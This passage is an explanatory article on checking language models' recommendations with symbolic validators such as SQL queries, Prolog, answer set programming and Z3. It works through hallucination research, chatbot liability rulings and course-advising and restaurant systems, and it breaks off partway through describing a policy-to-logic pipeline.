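# Checking language models' recommendations with databases and logic programs: designs, evidence and limits

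## Invented and rule-breaking recommendations, and what a symbolic validator is

A symbolic validator is a program that checks facts or options against stored records and explicit rules, and always gives the same verdict for the same input. Developers attach validators to language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, when the models advise people on what to study, what to buy, which medicine to take or whether an airline owes them a refund. The model interprets the person's request and writes the reply, while the validator determines which facts are true and which options the rules allow. Developers divide the work this way because a language model on its own can make false statements and recommend things that the organisation's rules forbid.

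### Why fluent text can be false

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far, including the user's question, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities come from training. Engineers first adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text, then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers.

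This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. A model trained on thousands of course catalogues can produce a plausible entry, such as "CS 347, Applied Cryptography, spring term", whether or not the college teaches the course. Models are often right because true continuations are often probable. But when the training text had little on a subject, or a fact is local and changed recently, a false continuation can be just as probable, and it is worded just as confidently.

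Researchers call a language model's statement a hallucination if it is invented or if the model's sources do not support it. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, separates factuality, which is correctness about the world, from faithfulness, which is adherence to the text supplied to the model. In one of Cossio's examples, an article reports that the American drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary states that the regulator rejected it.

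Cossio also sets out a proof that no amount of training can remove hallucination altogether. Let *f* be the function that gives the one correct output *f(s)* for each input *s*, and let *h[i]* be the model after its *i*-th stage of training. The model hallucinates with respect to *f* if at every stage there is some input *s* for which *h[i](s)* ≠ *f(s)*. The proof constructs such an *f* by choosing a different input for each stage and defining the correct output for that input as something other than what the model produces at that stage. The model therefore makes at least one error at every stage.

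This argument is sound, but it matters less in practice than Cossio suggests. The proof defines *f* only so that it differs from the model's output, and the theorem gives no error rate for any real task. For a finite course catalogue, a plain table of correct answers makes no mistakes. The formal definition also counts "I don't know" as an error, because only *f(s)* is correct. The argument applies to every computable program, including validators. A validator avoids the problem by handling only a narrow set of questions whose answers are in its records. What chatbots have done in practice and how models behave in tests are better reasons for an outside check.

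### False facts and broken rules

A policy violation is an answer or action that breaks a written rule, whether or not its facts are true. The two faults are independent, as this example shows. Ana, a second-year student, has passed calculus but not statistics. The course catalogue lists Databases, which has no prerequisite, and Machine Learning, which requires statistics. A privacy rule bars the adviser from revealing other students' results.

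| The adviser's answer | Hallucination? | Policy violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Take Databases. | No | No |
| Take Machine Learning. (Ana lacks the prerequisite.) | No | Yes |
| Take Quantum Finance. (The college has no such course.) | Yes | No |
| Your friend Ben failed Databases last year. (True, but private.) | No | Yes |

A perfect fact-checker would pass the second and fourth answers. A check on prerequisites alone might well pass the third, because a course that does not exist has no prerequisites that Ana could be missing. If the college adds a rule that advisers may recommend only listed courses, the third answer becomes both invented and rule-breaking. The fourth answer recommends nothing, so a program that checks only the recommended course would never examine it.

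### Companies that answered for their chatbots

Courts and tribunals have already held companies responsible for false statements by chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the false statement concerned a refund rule. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within the week. An Air Canada representative eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not give him a refund.

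Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure it was accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The chatbot may not have used a language model, though the case is often described as if it did. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it ran, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT.

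A German case of 2026 concerned an AI chatbot that Aesthetify, a company offering cosmetic treatments, had put on its website to answer visitors' questions. The lawyer Eckert (2026) recounts in *Liability for AI* that the bot described the two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and in aesthetic medicine, titles that neither doctor held. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, has published the judgment. According to the judgment, the website had never presented the directors as specialists, but at some point it had advertised employed doctors, some of them former employees, who did hold a specialist title in plastic surgery. The bot may have attached their title to the directors.

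On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop. The law firm Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that a chatbot's answers count as the conduct of the company that deploys it, so an answer that breaches competition law is the company's own breach. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not yet final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Sixteen days after the Hamm ruling, the LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled similarly on the AI-written overviews that a search engine shows above its results. It treated them as the operator's own content and held the operator directly liable for untrue claims in them about companies.

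In both chatbot cases, the company already had the correct answer. The refund deadline and the doctor's title could each be stored in one row of a table, and a program that compared the draft reply with that row would have caught the error. Both chatbots made factual errors. Air Canada's chatbot misstated a rule but could not issue refunds. If it had issued the refund itself, it would also have broken the rule.

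### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how models behave when they lack an answer. Its benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, consists of factual questions on business, law, health, the humanities, science and software engineering. The firm sorts the responses into correct, incorrect, partial and not attempted, and defines the hallucination rate as

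incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The rate is the share of false answers among the questions that a model either answered incorrectly or declined to answer. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The October figures in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) range from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

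The 59% is a share of the questions not answered correctly, not of all answers. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the remaining 42% and comes to about 5 false answers per 100 questions. For Opus 5.5, the firm reports a net score of 48, on a scale where false answers cancel out correct ones. Combined with its rate of 50%, that implies roughly 65 correct and 17 false answers per 100 questions. Opus 5.5 thus answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave over three times as many false answers.

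So knowledge and restraint are separate properties, and newer models are not reliably more restrained. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. It rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate for Google's models rose from Argon to Carbon while accuracy improved by ten points. Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed the way developers and testers grade models, because if they penalize a wrong answer no more than a blank, a model scores best by attempting every question.

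These questions are hard, and the October revision of the benchmark removed the ones that had become too easy. A course adviser that has the catalogue has less need to guess, so the figures do not predict how often it will invent a course. But a model cannot have learned from its training what is in a college's current timetable or a shop's stock this morning. When the software fails to supply that information, whether the model invents an answer depends on the tendency that this rate measures. Even at 4%, a thousand such gaps would produce about forty false answers. The rate does not indicate how often a model will break policy, since a factually correct answer can still break a rule.

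### Four tools for checking

The simplest check is a database query. A database holds records in tables, and a query in the language SQL asks for the rows that meet a condition:

```sql
SELECT code, title FROM courses
WHERE code = 'CS347' AND term = 'spring';
```

The query returns the row for CS 347 if the college teaches it in spring. If a model invented the course, the query returns nothing, and the surrounding program can remove the course from the reply.

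Rules that build on other rules suit a logic program, which is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. The software that works out what follows from the facts and rules, or whether they can all hold together, is the solver. Prolog, a programming language from the 1970s, is the classic example. Here `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `\+` means "there is no way to show that":

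```prolog
may_take(S, C) :- course(C), \+ missing(S, C).
missing(S, C)  :- prerequisite(C, P), \+ passed(S, P).
```

Student S may take C if C is a course and S is missing nothing for it; S is missing something if C has a prerequisite P that S has not passed. When asked whether Ana may take Machine Learning, Prolog finds the course, finds statistics among its prerequisites, and searches for a record that Ana passed statistics. There is none, so `missing` holds and `may_take` fails. The program can also report which prerequisite caused the failure, and the language model can pass that on to Ana. The condition `course(C)` rejects courses that are not in the database, such as Quantum Finance. Without it, the program would approve Quantum Finance, since nobody can be missing a prerequisite for a course that has none on record.

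Both lines rely on the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not recorded as false. People read a train timetable the same way: if it doesn't list a 9.15, they conclude that no train leaves then. The assumption is reasonable where the records are complete. Where they are not, the harm depends on which record is missing. If Ana passed statistics at another college and nobody entered the credit, the program wrongly refuses her, and she can complain. If a pharmacy's program approves a drug unless the patient has a recorded allergy to it, the program will approve the drug for an allergic patient whose allergy nobody entered.

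Many policies consist of a general rule with exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions. Answer set programming, a form of logic programming, handles these well:

```prolog
may_register(S) :- student(S), not blocked(S).
blocked(S) :- unpaid_fees(S), not payment_plan(S).
```

By default, a student may register, but unpaid fees block registration unless the student has a payment plan. If the facts are that Ana is a student and has unpaid fees, the solver derives that she is blocked. If we add the fact that she has a payment plan, it no longer derives that, and derives `may_register(ana)` instead. These rules need a logic in which a new fact can cancel an old conclusion, which ordinary mathematical logic doesn't allow.

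The solver's output is an answer set, which is a set of statements, each supported by the rules. A candidate set can be tested by deleting every rule that contains "not x" for some x in the set, then removing the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. The candidate is an answer set if it equals the smallest set of statements that follows from the remaining rules. In the first version of Ana's case, the set with `blocked(ana)` passes this test. A set with `may_register(ana)` in its place fails because the second rule still produces `blocked(ana)`. Some programs have several answer sets, which is useful when each represents a different legal timetable, and a program whose requirements conflict may have none.

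Sums, limits and dates are the territory of constraint solvers such as Z3, which Microsoft Research developed. Ana already carries 12 credits, the limit is 18, and the model proposes courses worth 9 more. In Z3's Python form:

```python
solver.add(total == 12 + extra, total <= 18)
solver.add(extra == 9)
```

Z3 returns "unsat", short for unsatisfiable: no values make all the statements true together. With 6 extra credits it returns "sat".

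Z3 does not make the closed-world assumption, which can confuse programmers used to Prolog. It lets an unrecorded number take any value. Suppose a scholarship requires an average of at least 3.0 and Ana's average is missing from the records. Given only the condition that her average is at least 3.0, Z3 returns "sat" because some number satisfies it. That shows she might qualify. To prove that she does, the program must add the opposite condition, an average below 3.0, to the recorded facts and get "unsat". Here it would get "sat" again, so her eligibility is still unproven and the validator should not approve the recommendation.

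### Retrieval, model judges and safety classifiers

Developers have other ways to constrain a model's answers, and three of them resemble validation. The most common is retrieval, in which a search program finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before it writes. This supplies facts that the training text lacked, but the model still composes the answer token by token and can contradict the retrieved passage, as the Ebola summary did. Retrieval gives the model the prerequisite list, while a validator compares Ana's record with the list and returns a yes or a no. The two are easy to combine, and in Aurora, a course-advising system, the checks on facts and rules come before the model writes anything.

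Another approach is to have a second language model judge whether the draft answer complies with the written policy. This model judge doesn't require formalisation, which means translating the policy into facts and rules for a solver, and it can handle phrases like "reasonable notice" that are hard to define exactly. But its verdict is generated in the same way as the answer it checks. The verdict can change when someone rewords the answer or runs the judge again, and the judge can misread the policy just as the first model did. How much these weaknesses matter has to be measured, and researchers have compared model judges with solvers in experiments.

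A trained safety classifier is a smaller model that developers fit to labelled examples of, say, threats or instructions for making weapons. It scores each text, and the system blocks any that score above a threshold. With its settings fixed, a classifier may be as repeatable as a validator, but the two use different information. "Take Machine Learning" does not resemble harmful text, and a classifier that sees only that sentence cannot check it against Ana's transcript, as a validator can. If the college drops the statistics requirement, a clerk deletes one line from the validator's records, whereas a classifier trained to enforce the old requirement would need retraining on new examples.

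## Checking facts and rules before the model writes

Aurora is a course adviser whose language model sees only courses that a database and a logic program have already approved. Lugones, Oliveira and colleagues (*Aurora*, 2026) present it as a response to the shortage of advisers at American universities, where one adviser often serves more than 300 students. They argue that a model alone invents courses and breaks prerequisites, while rules alone cannot handle the many ways students phrase a question. Aurora therefore uses a symbolic validator to establish the facts and the permitted options before the model writes.

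### From a question to a list of courses

Omar, a computer science student, has passed Programming 1. He asks Aurora what to take in spring and adds that he may take up to 7 credits. Five courses in his degree programme remain:

| Course | Credits | Prerequisite | Taught in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Structures | 4 | Programming 1 | Spring |
| Databases | 3 | Programming 1 | Spring |
| Networks | 4 | Programming 1 | Spring |
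| Machine Learning | 3 | Data Structures | Spring |
| Statistics | 3 | None | Autumn only |

Aurora begins with intent recognition, which sorts the request by its goal. A student may want a schedule for next term, a plan for the whole degree, courses that teach a particular skill, or something outside the system's scope. Named-entity recognition then picks out words that refer to database entries, such as a degree programme, a course code or a skill. For Omar, these steps identify a request for a next-term schedule in computer science, for spring, with a limit of 7 credits. The list of courses he has passed comes from his student record.

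These values go into a database query that cuts the catalogue down to a list of candidates. In simplified form, Omar's query is:

```sql
SELECT course FROM programme_courses
WHERE programme = 'Computer Science'
  AND credits <= 7
  AND course NOT IN ('Programming 1');
```

The query returns all five courses. Its credit condition compares each course separately with the limit, so it removes nothing here and doesn't check whether two courses together exceed 7 credits. The query that Lugones and colleagues print works the same way. They write that this filter also applies term constraints, but the printed query has no condition on the term. Statistics therefore remains in the results, and the next step has to catch it.

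That step is a Prolog program that checks prerequisites, credit caps, the term in which the college teaches each course, and co-requisites (courses that a student must take together, such as a lecture course and its laboratory). It rejects Machine Learning because Omar has not passed Data Structures, and Statistics because the college does not teach it in spring.

Data Structures, Databases and Networks remain, but Omar can't take all three because they total 11 credits. He can take Databases with either Data Structures or Networks, for 7 credits in each case. Data Structures and Networks together come to 8, which is too many. Any single course leaves room for another, so the permitted set contains two full plans.

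Both plans obey every rule, so the rules do not determine the answer. Favouring Data Structures because it leads to Machine Learning is sensible, but that preference isn't in the policy, and it is a poor one if Omar wants to work on networks. Aurora builds in this preference when it plans a whole degree. It ranks courses by "unlock weight", the number of later courses each one makes available. Data Structures scores 1 and the other two score 0.

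### What the model receives

Aurora then assembles a prompt from labelled blocks of evidence. They contain the student's question, the courses already passed, a record for each approved course and, where useful, a chain of prerequisites. Below them comes a short frame that answers the questions who, what, when, where, why and how. A shortened version for Omar might look like this:

```
STUDENT_HISTORY   Programming 1
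COURSE_FACT       Data Structures, 4 credits
COURSE_FACT       Databases, 3 credits
COURSE_FACT       Networks, 4 credits
PREREQ_CHAIN      Data Structures <- Programming 1
WHO               B.S. Computer Science
WHAT              spring schedule, at most 7 credits
WHEN              spring
HOW               using the approved courses above
```

Fixed instructions tell the model to use only this material, write a reasoning section followed by an answer, and reply INSUFFICIENT_CONTEXT if information it needs is missing. The model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that runs on a consumer graphics card. The selection also keeps the prompt short, averaging 492 tokens in the tests, compared with roughly 12,600 for the whole catalogue.

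The INSUFFICIENT_CONTEXT reply works only if the model detects that information is missing and follows the instruction, and models differ widely in how often they guess instead. Aurora relies less on the model for requests outside its scope, such as a question about coping with a difficult class. For these requests, the software retrieves no courses, leaves the prompt empty and returns a standard fallback.

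The last line of the frame, like the corresponding line in the sample prompt that Lugones and colleagues print, tells the model to use the vetted courses without naming a selection. Given Omar's prompt in this form, a model could recommend Data Structures with Networks. Prolog approved both courses, but together they exceed his limit. The paper says that Prolog enforces credit caps, so the software may sometimes pass on a finished schedule, but the printed prompt leaves the final combination to the model.

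However this works, Aurora has the practical advantage of keeping the database query, the Prolog trace and the evidence blocks for each recommendation. If Omar receives bad advice, a human adviser can look for the record or rule that caused it, which is impossible when a model answers from its training alone.

### The argument for the design

Lugones and colleagues claim that Aurora's recommendations comply with policy. The claim rests on four premises:

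1. The records are true, and the rules say what the policy says.
2. The software translates the request correctly.
3. The solver derives only what follows from the facts and rules.
4. The text says only what the validator checked.

If all four premises hold, the adviser's recommendation contains nothing invented or forbidden. The argument is valid as long as "checked" in the last premise means that the whole recommendation was checked, not just each course in it. If any one premise fails, the advice can be bad.

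Suppose Networks also requires Computer Architecture, but a clerk forgot to enter this. Prolog approves Networks, the model reports the approval accurately, and Omar enrols in a course he is not allowed to take. Every program works as designed, but under the closed-world assumption Prolog treats the unrecorded prerequisite as nonexistent.

*KnowPlan* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a plan satisfies the rules that software has gathered but breaks the real ones. The system reads university websites, extracts courses and requirements, and gives them to an exact solver that plans a student's degree. The team tested each plan against a second set of rules that people had checked. With a simple web crawler supplying the rules, the planner issued plans for 895 of 1,000 requests; 881 passed and 14 broke the real rules. With the team's own extraction method, the planner issued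 995 plans and all of them passed. If the team had tested the plans against the extracted rules, a crawler that missed a prerequisite would have seemed to do better, because the planner would have had one fewer rule to satisfy.

The second premise fails if Omar asks for 7 credits on top of a course he has already booked, but the software records a total limit of 7. The fourth fails if the model adds that Databases meets on Tuesday mornings even though no record gives a time.

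Even when all four premises hold, the conclusion is modest. An adviser that answered INSUFFICIENT_CONTEXT to every question would never say anything invented or forbidden. Nor does the conclusion say anything about the choice between Omar's two plans. If the model steered men towards Data Structures and women towards Databases with Networks, every single recommendation would still pass. Fair advice therefore needs a further premise:

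5. The choice within the permitted set is unbiased.

Lugones and colleagues concede that their design cannot remove the model's own biases, and claim only that it leaves them less room.

Ensuring that a plan is legal also does little to make it suit the student. Cao and colleagues score each plan on the student's interests, workload and other preferences. A solver that considered only the requirements scored 0.746, hardly better than the 0.736 of a language model planning by itself. Their full system scored 0.868. It applies the requirements first and then uses the student's preferences to choose among the legal plans, so no preference can override a requirement. This makes the basis of the choice explicit, though someone still has to decide how much each preference counts.

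### Courses added after the check

The premise about the solver looks the safest of the five. Prolog applies its rules mechanically, and nothing in Aurora's evaluation suggests that it does so wrongly. But Aurora's planner for whole degrees changes the list of courses after testing it. According to the algorithm that Lugones and colleagues print, the planner goes through these steps for each term:

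1. Find the remaining courses whose prerequisites the student has passed.
2. Rank them by unlock weight and take the highest until the credit limit is full.
3. Add any co-requisites.
4. Add any missing prerequisites or permitted alternatives.
5. Trim or pad the list to respect the credit limit and a minimum of three courses.
6. Count everything on the list as passed and move on to the next term.

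The printed algorithm tests eligibility only in step 1. Suppose Networks has a laboratory course as a co-requisite, and the laboratory requires Electronics, which Omar hasn't taken. Step 3 adds the laboratory, and step 4 adds Electronics, apparently to the same term. Step 5 may then remove one of them to get back under the limit. Step 6 treats the remaining courses as passed, so a mistake in the first term can make later courses look eligible.

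Even without a laboratory, no plan can satisfy both Omar's limit of 7 credits and the minimum of three courses, because his three smallest remaining courses total 9 credits. A constraint solver given both rules would return "unsat". The algorithm requires the planner to follow both rules but doesn't specify what happens when it can't.

Another risk arises when step 1 finds no eligible course. The planner then takes the first remaining course and schedules it alongside as many of its prerequisites as will fit, even though the student should have passed them beforehand. This happens only when the student lacks a prerequisite from outside the degree programme. Prerequisites never form a circle, so at least one remaining course does not depend on any of the others, and only a missing outside prerequisite can make that course ineligible.

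None of this is a fault in Prolog. The premise holds for the solver, but not for the printed planner as a whole, because ordinary code edits the solver's result. Lugones and colleagues label the algorithm as high-level, and their software may test the finished plan again. Such a test would be short. With the `may_take` rule from Ana's example and a few more facts, it could read:

```prolog
legal(S, Term, Plan) :-
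    forall(member(C, Plan), (offered(C, Term), may_take(S, C))),
    forall((member(C, Plan), corequisite(C, D)),
           (member(D, Plan) ; passed(S, D))),
    credits(Plan, Total), cap(S, Max), Total =< Max.
```

The semicolon means "or", and `forall` requires the second condition to hold in every case where the first does. A plan is legal if the college offers every course that term, the student may take each one, every co-requisite is in the plan or already passed, and the credits stay within the limit. Data Structures with Networks fails on the last line. This test would catch every error described above except a conflict between rules, provided it runs for each term, after all the additions and just before the model writes.

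Another solution is to let the solver build the plan, so that no other code needs to edit it. Hahn, Martens and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Study Regulations in Answer Set Programming*, did this for degree regulations at the University of Potsdam. They define a study plan as a sequence of semesters *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ, each a set of modules, and represent every regulation *r* as the set of all sequences that satisfy it. A plan is legal if it belongs to every one of these sets:

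(*S*₁, …, *S*ₙ) ∈ *r*₁ ∩ *r*₂ ∩ … ∩ *r*ₖ.

Their program generates ways to distribute the modules over the semesters and discards any that break a regulation. Each answer set is a complete plan that follows the regulations.

Their example is a 120-credit master's degree in which students need at least 90 credits before their thesis semester. One legal plan has 30 credits in the first semester, 27 in the second, 33 in the third and the 30-credit thesis in the fourth, so the student begins the thesis with exactly 90. If a six-credit module moves from the third semester to the fourth, the student begins the thesis with only 84. The module has no prerequisite and the college offers it in both terms, so checking it alone would not reveal the problem. The solver rejects the plan because the regulation applies to the entire sequence.

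The solver found a four-semester plan in under a second, but Hahn and colleagues have not tested the method on larger problems. They also observe that regulations leave a lot open, including how many credits to take each semester, so many plans are legal. Their interface lets the student choose the modules. For each semester, it lists only those that appear there in at least one legal plan, and it updates the list after every selection. Omar would see Data Structures, Databases and Networks, and once he picked Networks, only Databases would remain.

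### What Aurora's evaluation measured

Lugones and colleagues tested Aurora on 20 questions, asking each one five times. The questions covered next-term schedules, whole degrees, particular skills and matters outside the system's scope. The student profiles were simulated and spanned four degree programmes, and the catalogue came from one university. Two senior students acting as advisers wrote reference answers independently, then agreed on a common version. For comparison, the team put the same questions to the same 7-billion-parameter model without retrieval or rules.

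| Measure | Aurora | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity to the reference answer | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Precision, recall and F1 for courses | 0.81 to 0.83 | Near zero |
| Mean response time | 0.71 seconds | 59.2 seconds |

Precision is the share of recommended courses that appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of reference courses that the system recommended. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Aurora matched the reference exactly, for an F1 of 1, in about half of the questions within its scope. Since the average F1 was around 0.82, the other half must have averaged about 0.64.

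These scores measure agreement with two students, not whether the recommendations obey the rules. Suppose the reference for Omar is Data Structures with Databases. If Aurora recommends Databases with Networks, which breaks no rule, precision and recall are both 0.5 because one of the two courses matches the reference. Data Structures with Networks, which does break a rule, gets the same scores for the same reason. Lugones and colleagues do not report how many of Aurora's recommendations broke a rule, which is the figure that would test their claim most directly.

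The similarity score is even further from compliance. To calculate it, a program converts each answer into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

Texts on the same subject in similar words have embeddings that point in almost the same direction, even when the texts disagree about what matters. In one example in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), two contradictory answers have a mean similarity of 0.91. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a pair of sentences about grant funding that differ by two harmless words and score 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raised the score to 0.98. An adviser's otherwise suitable answer that names one forbidden course could easily score 0.93.

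The gap between Aurora and the model alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model never saw the catalogue and the researchers scored it on the course codes in its answers. It had no reliable way of knowing the codes, so a score near zero was almost inevitable, however well it reasoned about prerequisites. The response times are also hard to compare fairly. DeepSeek's R1 models tend to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which probably accounts for most of the 59 seconds, and Aurora's average includes questions that it declined with an empty prompt.

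Repeating each question five times shows whether the answers are stable, but the sample is still 20 questions. Most importantly, Lugones and colleagues did not switch off one part of Aurora at a time, so giving the model the right courses might explain the entire improvement, with Prolog contributing nothing. They present the results as evidence of technical reliability in a simulation and leave trials with real students for later.

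### Separating the facts from the rules

Cao and colleagues come closer to the missing comparison. They gave the same complete curriculum data to a Qwen language model and an exact solver, then checked the plans with a separate program. The language model met every hard requirement in 73.5% of requests, and the solver did so in all of them. The model respected 88.6% of prerequisites, and Cao and colleagues attribute its failures mainly to workload limits, courses that exclude one another and other policies that are easy to state but easy to overlook. Putting correct facts in the prompt was therefore not enough to make the model follow the rules, at least for plans that span several years.

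*Model-Driven Requirements Configuration with Three-Valued Uncertainty Scoring* (2026) isolates the validator's effect more directly, in a different field. The system helps people specify software, and the researchers ran it on 37 project descriptions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Adding the validator cut the share of specifications that broke a structural rule from 51.4% to 5.4%. A plain model broke a rule in 64.9% of cases, and adding retrieval raised this to 94.6%, apparently because the model followed the retrieved material too closely. The sample is small and the result does not mean that retrieval usually does harm, but it does show that a model can break more rules when it has more information.

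Supplying the catalogue does not always prevent invented courses either. *SmartCourse* (2025), another course adviser, gave its model the student's transcript and degree plan. The model still occasionally suggested courses that were not on the official list, and SmartCourse now filters the suggestions against the catalogue.

### Earlier restaurant advisers

*Reliable Natural Language Understanding with Large Language Models and Answer Set Programming* (Rajasekharan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) had already used Aurora's division of labour in a framework called STAR. One of STAR's applications was a restaurant concierge. OpenAI's GPT-3 turns the customer's words into predicates, which are short logical statements such as `prefer(curry)`. The answer set programming system s(CASP) then combines these with a restaurant database and a few common-sense rules. If necessary information is missing,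 such as a price range, the concierge asks the customer for it. Otherwise it looks for a restaurant, and GPT-3 turns the result back into English.

To see what the solver added, Rajasekharan and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the entire restaurant database and three sample conversations, and had it act as the concierge without the solver. A customer asked for Mexican food at a higher price. GPT-3 recommended The Wrestlers and described its prices as moderate, which was closer to the customer's request but wrong, because the database listed the restaurant as cheap. This is a single conversation with an old model, but checking before generation should prevent exactly this kind of error.

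Rajasekharan and colleagues found that STAR's solver helped a weaker model but not a stronger one. They tested it on QuaRel, a set of questions about everyday physics, such as whether carpet resists a toy car more than wood does if the car rolls further on wood. With Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, the solver raised accuracy from 63.5% to 85.2%. Davinci, the largest version, scored 90.5% on QuaRel and 100% on simple algebra problems, with or without the solver.

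The benefit in accuracy therefore depends on the model, and Aurora's 7-billion-parameter model is far weaker than the best models of 2026. A stronger model might handle Omar's request well without Prolog, but it would not provide a proof that can be inspected or guarantee the same verdict from the same facts every time.

In *Automated Interactive Domain-Specific Conversational Agents that Understand Human Dialogs*, Zeng, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2023) developed the concierge into AutoConcierge, which recommends restaurants near the University of Texas at Dallas. It stores nine properties for each restaurant and keeps a running list of what the customer wants and does not want. When no restaurant fits, s(CASP) works out which requirement to relax. In one conversation, the program reported finding family-friendly Italian restaurants but none within the customer's budget.

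When several restaurants fit, AutoConcierge recommends the first on its list and moves to the next if the customer asks for another. The language model doesn't choose among them, so its biases cannot affect the choice, but the order of the records can. AutoConcierge recommends an equally suitable restaurant lower on the list only when a customer turns down those above it.

A common-sense rule can differ from what people mean. AutoConcierge has a rule that associates curry with Indian and Thai food, so when a customer said that anything except curry would do, the program excluded every Indian and Thai restaurant, even those that serve plenty of other dishes. A Japanese restaurant with curry on its menu would have remained eligible.

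Zeng and colleagues supported the design with sample conversations, response times and a comparison with Microsoft's Bing AI, which recommended restaurants more than ten miles away as being within two miles. They rejected judging conversations by similarity to an expected answer, a measure Aurora later relied on. Instead, they proposed criteria such as correctness, consistency and the ability to explain an answer, but did not score the systems numerically on them.

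*Reliable Conversational Agents under ASP Control that Understand Natural Language* (Zeng, 2025) describes a later version that uses GPT-4 and argues that a language model should only translate between text and logic. Zeng's next program, AutoCompanion, which chats about films and books, departs from that principle. It uses plots generated by GPT-4 because detailed plots for thousands of films and books are hard to collect. The logic program still chooses the next topic, but nothing checks whether the plots are correct.

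Even with complete records, AutoConcierge could give the wrong answer. It suggested Cappuccino Italian Bistro to a customer looking for pizza, who asked for another suggestion and was pleased with Palio's Pizza Cafe. When the customer then asked for "its address", the program gave Cappuccino's address. The most likely explanation is that the software recorded a request for an address without recording which restaurant "its" referred to, and searched again from the top of the list. A check of facts and rules could not catch this error, because the address was real and no rule forbade giving it.

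## Turning written policies and users' requests into logic

Aurora's first two premises are that the records and rules are right and that the software translates the student's request correctly. Both depend on accurately turning policies and users' words into logic. The solver never compares its input with the original wording, so it draws conclusions from a wrong fact as if it were correct.

### Four ways to reach a wrong fee

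Suppose an airline carries a bag of up to 23 kg free and charges $100 for a heavier one. Members of its loyalty scheme don't pay the $100, and staff may waive it if the passenger has a reasonable cause. A programmer might write:

```prolog
fee(P, 100) :- bag_weight(P, W), W > 23, not exempt(P).
exempt(P)   :- member(P).
exempt(P)   :- reasonable_cause(P).
```

Mei asks the airline's chatbot what her bag will cost. Four separate faults could lead it to quote $100 when she should pay nothing:

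| Fault | Mei's case | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A record is stale or missing | Her bag weighs 25 kg. She joined the loyalty scheme this morning, but the membership table updates overnight. | Update the record |
| A rule is wrong or missing | Her bag weighs 25 kg and she has been a member for years, but the programmer left out the second line. | Correct the program |
| The model misreads the request | Her bag weighs 50 pounds, just under 23 kg, and the model records 50 kg. | Correct the extracted fact |
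| A term needs judgement | Her 25 kg bag contains a breathing machine, and no rule defines a reasonable cause. | Let a person decide, or define the term |

The quote is the same in all four cases, and the solver makes no mistake in any of them. The missing line overcharges every member with a heavy bag until somebody notices, while the misreading may disappear if Mei rephrases her question. Faults in the passenger's favour can last longer, since few passengers complain about being undercharged.

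How much harm a missing record does depends partly on the logic. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe FrameX, a rule engine that can treat a missing fact as unknown unless the programmer has declared that kind of record complete, in which case it treats the fact as false. If the airline doesn't declare its membership records complete, the solver can't conclude that Mei owes $100 just because her record is missing, and the chatbot can ask whether she is a member. This doesn't help with out-of-date records, such as one that still lists a membership that lapsed yesterday.

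Some errors in rules are harder to spot than a missing line. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists typical errors in translating sentences into logic, including a lost negation, "and" in place of "if", and a reversed condition. Reversed conditions are easy to overlook. For example, "Only students who have paid may register" makes payment necessary, but the rule `may_register(S) :- paid(S)` makes it sufficient, so a student who has paid can register even without the prerequisites.

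### Policy-as-Logic

Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, use language models for both translations and leave the decision to a solver. Their system works in five steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 reads the written policy and produces an answer set program. It also produces a schema, which lists the facts that the program needs. This happens once per policy.
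2. For each query, another model fills in the schema. It sees the query and the schema, but not the full policy.
3. Ordinary code converts the completed schema into logical facts.
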